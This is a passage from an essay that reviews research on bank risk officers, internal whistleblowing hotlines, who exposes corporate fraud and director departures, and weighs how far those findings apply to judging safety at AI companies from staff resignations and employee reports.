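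Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured how much power risk experts had at 74 large American bank holding companies. They rated each company's risk management on factors such as the chief risk officer's rank and pay relative to the chief executive's. Banks with stronger risk management took less risk before the 2008 crisis and were in less danger during it.

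The link between powerful risk officers and safer banks doesn't prove that the officers made their banks safer, because cautious banks may have been more willing to give a risk officer power. An outsider can still use the link to judge whether a bank is cautious, but a regulator deciding whether to require every bank to appoint a risk officer needs to know whether the officer causes the caution.

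The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer, and those with at least $10 billion to have a risk committee on the board. The banks that had to create these posts did not become clearly safer, and by some measures they took more risk. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out that JPMorgan had both a chief risk officer and a risk committee when it lost $6 billion on a failed trading strategy in 2012.

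A vacancy may count against a company more than an appointment counts in its favor. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, according to Banking Dive, and it collapsed in March 2023. That is only one bank, but it is a reason to pay some attention to the ten months OpenAI went without a head of preparedness.

### Why many internal complaints can be a good sign

Employees can also warn managers without leaving. American listed companies must give staff a way to report problems, and many pay an outside firm to run an anonymous hotline. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses records from the largest of these firms, NAVEX Global, covering nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 companies. About 55% of the reports were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Another 16% concerned business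 integrity, including bribery and false records, and 8% workplace safety. Fewer than 1% were about accounting, the subject that had led Congress to require these reporting systems.

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal whistleblowing reports later had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they had them, although a large number of reports might be expected to mean that a company has many problems. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study. An increase of one standard deviation in use of the reporting system, a fairly large difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less in settlements.

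The number of reports depends on how many problems a company has and how many of them employees are willing to report. Suppose, with invented figures, that one company has 150 problems. Its staff trust the hotline and report 60% of the problems, and managers fix 80% of those reported. The company receives 90 reports and has 78 problems left. Another company starts with 100 problems, but its staff report 10% of them and managers fix half of those. It receives 10 reports and has 95 problems left.

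Companies where staff used the hotline less also tended to have weaker governance and more signs that managers had adjusted the accounts to raise reported profits. Those companies may have discouraged reports, or employees may have seen no point in making them. Stubben and Welch could not randomly assign hotlines to companies, so good management may explain why companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits. This weakens the evidence that hotlines prevent trouble, though heavy use can still be a sign of a well-run company.

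They also found no evidence that companies with more internal reports had more staff go to regulators. An AI company therefore has little reason to fear that encouraging internal dissent will lead more staff to take their concerns outside the company.

### Who exposes fraud

Some warnings do reach people outside the company. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the 152 cases that a company's own management and controls had not revealed, more than any other group. The media and industry regulators accounted for 13% each, auditors for about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission for 7%.

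Employees do well at exposing fraud because they come across evidence at work, whereas an investor or regulator has to look for it. But employees exposed 17% of the frauds, so others exposed more than four in five. A lack of whistleblowers at an AI company is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong there.

A scandal's best-known insider may not be the person who broke the story. Dyck and colleagues credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with breaking the story of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, although many people remember Sherron Watkins as the whistleblower. Watkins supplied details when the scandal was already emerging. Most of the AI researchers who resigned in 2026 were in a similar position.

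Employees who exposed fraud often suffered for it. In 45% of the cases that employees revealed, no whistleblower was named. Of those who came forward by name, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Many told journalists that they would not do it again.

Financial rewards made employees more likely to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports fraud against the American government can receive 15–30% of the money recovered. These rewards matter most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of health care frauds, but only 14% of those in other industries. By contrast, Dyck and his co-authors found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect. That is a discouraging precedent for the new state laws that protect AI employees without offering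 them a reward.

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018) links employee whistleblowing to quicker enforcement by regulators, larger penalties and longer prison sentences. But more serious frauds may attract more whistleblowers, which could explain part of the difference in penalties.

All this research covers only frauds that somebody discovered. The employees who spoke up were presumably the ones who expected the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks, so the typical employee may have even less reason to come forward.

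### How far the findings apply to AI companies

Financial misconduct leaves a public record. Nearly one in five company-years in the director study contained a bad event, and the law requires companies to announce many of these events. An AI catastrophe would be rare or unprecedented, and even common events require a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 18.8% to 21.9% in the share of company-years with a bad event, researchers would need about 2,600 company-years with a surprise departure and as many without one, or roughly 1,000 years of data from five AI companies.

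Departing directors and departing AI safety staff also differ in what they know. A director who quits before a company corrects its accounts may suspect that figures it has already published are false, whereas Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton were mainly worried about systems that nobody has built yet. The evidence on directors and fraud therefore applies better to claims about what a company has already done, such as Jan Leike's complaint about computing power, than to forecasts of disaster.

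Directors have a legal duty to oversee the company, and they receive reports on all parts of it. They may lose seats on other boards if it gets into a scandal, which gives them a strong reason to leave early. A safety researcher has no such duty, often sees only one part of the company's work and is unlikely to be blamed for an accident elsewhere in it. Researchers therefore have less reason to leave to protect their reputations, but they may also know less about the company as a whole.

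Researchers also change jobs more often than the directors did. About 7.5% of the directors left each year, a lower rate than SignalFire's figures imply for Anthropic or OpenAI, so a departure from an AI company is less surprising.

The largest obstacle is that people who leave AI companies often warn about the whole industry. Studies of directors compare companies that lost someone with companies that didn't, which works only if the reason for leaving is specific to the company. Fahlenbrach and colleagues noted that a director who leaves several boards at once may have a reason unrelated to any of them, such as illness or a government job. Coxon's exit from the whole industry is similarly poor evidence for ranking AI companies. But a study that only compared AI companies with one another would not detect carelessness that was equal across all of them.

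The distinction between expected and surprising departures still applies despite these objections, because it doesn't depend on what kind of disaster might follow. An observer of AI companies could use a person's length of service, vesting dates, outside offers and whether their manager had just left to estimate how likely they were to leave. Coxon's exit just before his shares vested would count as a surprise, but a wave of departures after a share listing would not. The likelihood ratio of 1.2 can't be carried over to safety researchers, for whom the right figure could be higher or lower.

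The evidence on risk officers also applies quite well to AI companies, at least as a warning against judging a company by a job title. Heads of AI safety may be less likely than bankers to see their job as increasing profit, since many entered the field because they feared a catastrophe. But they work for companies that want to release models quickly, and could face pressure to show that safety work speeds up launches. Organisational licensing seems at least as likely at an AI company as at a bank. A company could look for it by checking whether engineers outside the safety team report fewer concerns after a prominent safety appointment.

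The finding on internal complaints is promising but needs more care when applied to AI companies, because most hotline reports are about personnel problems that a manager can investigate and fix, while a researcher may be worried about a danger that nobody knows how to fix. A company could receive hundreds of such warnings, take them all seriously and still be unsafe. Even so, staff are unlikely to keep reporting concerns to managers who ignore or punish them. When California publishes its first summary of reports from AI employees, a low total could mean that the companies have few problems or that their staff are afraid to report them.
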